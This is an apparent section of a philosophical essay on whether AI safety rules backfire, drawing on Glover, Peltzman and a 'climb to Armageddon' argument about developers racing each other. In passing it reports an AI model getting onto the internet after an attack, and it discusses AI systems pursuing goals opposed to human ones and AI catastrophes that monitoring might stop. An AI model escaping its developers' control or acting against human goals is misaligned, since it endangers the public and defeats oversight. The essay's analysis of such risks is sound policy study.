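But Williams accepts that the twenty deaths may be an outcome of Jim's refusal, and that the victims' relatives could truthfully tell Jim he might have prevented the deaths. He also thinks Jim could not defend himself by saying that the deaths were none of his business. So his view supports the claim that the rival is the source of the danger and deserves most of the blame, but it gives lawmakers no reason to ignore how rivals will react.

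Williams's defence of personal integrity also fits a government less well than it fits George. He remarks that the villagers rightly have no interest in Jim's integrity. The public is in much the same position, since it bears the risk whichever company causes the catastrophe. It would gain little from a law that kept its own country from being responsible for a catastrophe but made one more likely.

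Glover (1975) gives the consequentialist reply in *It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It*. He thinks that people who refuse to take part in something bad, whatever the result, may be keeping their own hands clean while others suffer for it. We can admire the character of someone who can't bring himself to shoot and still think he made the wrong decision. Glover also considers the common question "what if everyone did that?" A state in a nuclear stand-off that asked only this might conclude that it should disarm, and it could be destroyed if no other state did the same.

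Yet Glover argues that even if someone else would do the weapons research, it doesn't follow that taking the job is as good as refusing it. A chemist who refuses can look for more useful work, which the person who gets the job instead might never have done. A refusal on principle may also make weapons research slightly less respectable among colleagues. And a chemist who takes the job planning to work as slowly as possible has to deceive his employer every day, a habit that may spread to the rest of his life. Glover admits that these side effects won't always justify refusing. An obscure scientist with a large family and no other prospects might do best to take the job.

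Governments use the same excuse when they sell weapons. After police in Hong Kong used British-made tear gas on pro-democracy protesters in 2014, Philip Hammond, then the British foreign secretary, said they could have bought it from the United States, according to The Conversation's *Can selling weapons to oppressive and violent states ever be justified*. *Selling Arms and Expressing Harm* (2020) calls this the inconsequence argument and replies that such sales often leave the victims worse off than they would otherwise have been. In those cases, the excuse fails even if only consequences matter. Similarly, an AI company that says someone else would build its model anyway needs to show that the other company would build something equally dangerous equally soon.

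A company may instead say that its own contribution is too small to matter. Glover answers this with a story about 100 bandits who raid a village of 100 people. On the first raid, each bandit steals one villager's lunch, a plate of 100 beans. On the next, each takes one bean from every plate. No bandit has noticeably harmed any villager, but the villagers still go hungry. Glover concludes that each bandit is responsible for a hundredth of the total harm, which is one lunch. Similarly, if 100 research papers each brought dangerous AI three days closer, none would seem important, but together they would bring it ten months closer, so each paper's three days should be counted.

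The bandit principle doesn't show that taking the beans is wrong when somebody else would have taken exactly the same ones. Pomona College's *Making No Difference* (2021), a set of course notes on Glover's paper, explains that on Glover's view an act that really makes no difference isn't wrong. Whether one company's restraint is worthwhile would then depend on what the others would do.

### Drivers who take more risk

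Some safety measures change how dangerously people behave. In 1975 the economist Sam Peltzman examined American car safety rules, including those on seat belts. He concluded that protected drivers drove more recklessly because a crash was less likely to kill them, so there were more crashes, though each was less deadly for the people in the car. According to Robertson's summary of the claim in *A critical analysis of Peltzman's "The effects of automobile safety regulation"* (1977), extra deaths among people outside cars cancelled out the lives saved inside them.

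If Peltzman was right, the rules left total deaths about the same, so his result is an example of the futility claim, not of an overall backfire. But the rules would have backfired for pedestrians and cyclists, who would have faced more reckless drivers and got no protection from the belts.

Robertson thinks Peltzman was wrong because Peltzman combined death rates that he should have kept separate and used poor substitutes for things he couldn't measure. After correcting for this, Robertson found that regulation had reduced deaths among car occupants and had not affected pedestrian deaths. He found no sign of riskier driving. Crandall and Graham (1984), in *Automobile safety regulation and offsetting behaviour*, found some riskier driving, but its effect appeared to be much smaller than the protection from the safety devices.

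More recent evidence also suggests that drivers respond to safety measures. Econlib's *What the Peltzman Effect Is and Isn't* cites studies in which drivers with anti-lock brakes followed the car in front more closely. It also cites a 2010 study of NASCAR, the American stock-car racing series. After NASCAR made drivers wear a head-and-neck restraint, serious injuries to drivers almost disappeared, but accidents per race rose.

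Racing drivers are more like AI developers than ordinary motorists are, because both win by going faster. The restraint was still clearly worth having, since the driver wearing it is the person most likely to be hurt in a racing accident. But an AI catastrophe would mostly hurt people outside the company, so a safeguard that protected the developer and encouraged it to take more risks could do much more harm.

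A developer might respond to a safeguard much as these drivers did, for example by training a model that it would have considered too dangerous without better monitoring. When a rule makes the labs in Gan's model spend more on safety, they similarly race harder, though total risk still falls. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, as Gan summarises it, a race can go on forever if the risk of disaster is low, but not if it is high.

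A simplified version of Fudenberg and Koh's model shows how this could make a safeguard backfire. Suppose two companies always gain 3% from another month of progress, and stop once the monthly chance of disaster reaches that gain. The monthly chance starts at zero and rises by 0.1 percentage points a month, so they stop after 30 months. The total chance of a disaster before then is about 36%.

Now suppose a safeguard halves the danger at every stage. The companies continue for 60 months, until the monthly chance reaches 3% again, and the overall chance of a disaster rises to about 59%. If they had still stopped after 30 months, the safeguard would have cut the overall chance to about 20%.

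The result depends on profits growing by 3% a month indefinitely. If the gains shrank as the technology matured, the companies would stop sooner. But the safeguard does backfire here, even without an unregulated rival. Because both companies already have it, extending the rule to everyone wouldn't help, but limiting how far they could advance would.

### The doomed climber

Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne (2025) develop a similar idea into a general argument against AI safety measures in *AI Safety*, which has the subtitle "A Climb to Armageddon?" They ask the reader to imagine watching a rock climber who is certain to fall. When she is four feet up, she asks for chalk to improve her grip. The chalk won't prevent the fall, but it will let her climb higher first, so she may die instead of breaking a few bones. It would be wrong to give it to her. The argument about AI has four premises:

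1. AI will have a serious safety failure at some point. (The authors suggest counting any event directly responsible for at least 10,000 deaths.)
2. The more powerful one expects AI to be when it first fails, the worse one should expect things to go.
3. Safety measures raise the expected power of AI at its first failure.
4. People should not do what they expect to make things worse.

The argument isn't meant to apply to every safety measure. Sterilising surgical instruments or locking a door doesn't create a greater danger. AI is different, according to the argument, because safeguards let developers go on to build more powerful systems.

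Optimists reject the premise that failure is certain, because they think safety can improve faster than the danger grows. Cappelen and his co-authors reply that safeguards depend on fallible people to write the rules and the code. They add that safety gets harder to improve as it nears perfection, as a bullseye gets harder to hit when it shrinks, while doing damage takes no precision. AI could help with the safety work, but the more powerful it became, the more harm a brief lapse would do.

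These are good reasons to doubt that safety will ever be perfect. In a reply to critics in the journal *Philosophy of AI*, Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne add another by defending their view that AI systems will form goals that conflict with human ones. But a small yearly chance of failure makes failure practically certain only if development continues for long enough.

An invented example shows how much this matters. Suppose the first failure would kill one million people if it happened in the first year, two million in the second, four million in the third, and eight million in any later year. The table gives the expected deaths from that failure for safeguards of different quality.

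| Yearly chance of failure | If development never stops | If development and the danger end after three years |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 2.0 million | 1.5 million |
| 30% | 4.1 million | 1.3 million |
| 10% | 6.4 million | 0.6 million |

If development never stops, better safeguards only postpone the failure to a year when it kills more people, as the climbing argument predicts. But if development stops after three years, the same safeguards save lives, because they make it much more likely that no failure happens before then.

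So the argument is not an objection to stopping AI development. A LessWrong writer who admits to having only skimmed *AI Safety* complains that it overlooks the main measure that safety advocates such as Eliezer Yudkowsky want, a pause or halt in development. *AI Safety* does list a ban on some kinds of AI research and restrictions on hardware among the possible policy consequences.

The climbing argument therefore applies to different rules from the displacement argument. A pause keeps AI from becoming more powerful, but a long one gives rivals the most time to overtake. A safeguard that takes hardly any time can't shorten the leader's lead much, but it does nothing to stop AI from becoming more powerful.

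Other critics reject the focus on the first failure. The paper considers a terrorist who plans to blow up a village of 2,000 people, then a town of 30,000, then a city of 400,000. Someone who can save only the village should obviously do so, even though the first successful attack will then kill 30,000 people instead of 2,000. Cappelen and his co-authors agree about this case, but reply that nobody can be certain of a final AI catastrophe and that losing the village might frighten the town into protecting itself. They also suggest that preventing small disasters could make AI look safe, attract more investment and make the final catastrophe happen sooner.

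Much then depends on whether an early, smaller failure would make people stop. If it wouldn't, the larger failures would follow anyway. When every failure in the first three years of the invented example is counted, not just the first, expected deaths are 4.2 million with a 60% yearly chance of failure and 0.7 million with a 10% chance. Elsewhere, the paper expresses doubt that people can apply the lessons of one failure quickly enough to keep up with AI. That doubt weakens the paper's case, because it makes an early failure less useful as a warning. OpenAI resumed training soon after the Hugging Face attack, and two months later another of its models got onto the internet. But the attack was far below the paper's threshold of 10,000 deaths, and a disaster that large might change more minds.

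A third group of measures would soften the fall instead of preventing it, as reactor containment does. The authors do not object to ordinary measures of this kind, such as developing an antiviral for a virus that an AI system is about to spread. They worry that such measures could encourage faster development, and that undoing the damage from a powerful AI would be harder than preventing it. But they concede that handles fixed to the rock face could be a great idea, because the climber could use them both to avoid falling and to stop a fall. Monitoring an AI system may be similar, if it lets staff both prevent dangerous actions and stop an attack that has already begun.

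The argument is also weaker against a rule that binds only one company. Suppose two equally powerful AI companies each have a 60% yearly chance of a failure, and a rule cuts one company's chance to 10%. The chance of getting through a year without any failure rises from 16% to 36%. If the rule cut both companies' chances to 10%, the chance of a year without failure would rise to 81%. Under the one-company rule, the unregulated company would probably fail fairly early, while AI was still relatively weak, so the rule would do less to postpone the first failure to a more dangerous time.

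### Racing has effects on rivals too

If rivals' reactions count against a safety requirement, they must also count against a decision to race. Suppose a company rushes out a new model and raises its own risk of causing a catastrophe from 10% to 15%. Its competitor responds by shortening its tests, which raises its risk from 20% to 25%. If either system can cause the catastrophe and the risks are independent, total risk rises from 28% to about 36%. Without the competitor's response, it would have risen only to 32%. About half of the added danger therefore comes from the competitor's response, which the first company could have expected.

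Experiments give some reason to expect it. Fernández Domingos and Han note that in earlier studies of contests, people often took more risks when this improved their position relative to others, when they were unlikely to win, or when the winner took most of the reward. A company that quickly gets ahead can put its competitors in such situations, and it also gives them more to copy. Fernández Domingos and Han cite concerns that even talking about AI as a race may make developers less willing to cooperate on safety.

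Glover calls this kind of effect a spiral. When some people sell a currency, others lose confidence and sell too, which drives out still more buyers. Nobody can predict which sale will start the collapse, but Glover thinks a rational consequentialist should take a spiral into account whenever one is possible. One company could likewise start a spiral by skipping a test, or help prevent one by keeping it.

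When Anthropic dropped its promise to pause, it took competitors' reactions into account, and it does the same when it argues for a race to the top. It should therefore also consider the times when one of its own releases leads a competitor to hurry. Likewise, an American official who opposes a safety law because China would take advantage of it should also ask whether American racing would lead China to race, as Rendall and his co-authors fear.

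A company could instead insist that each developer is responsible only for its own systems. It would then have to accept that a safety law isn't responsible for what unregulated rivals do, so it could no longer cite those rivals as a reason to oppose the law.
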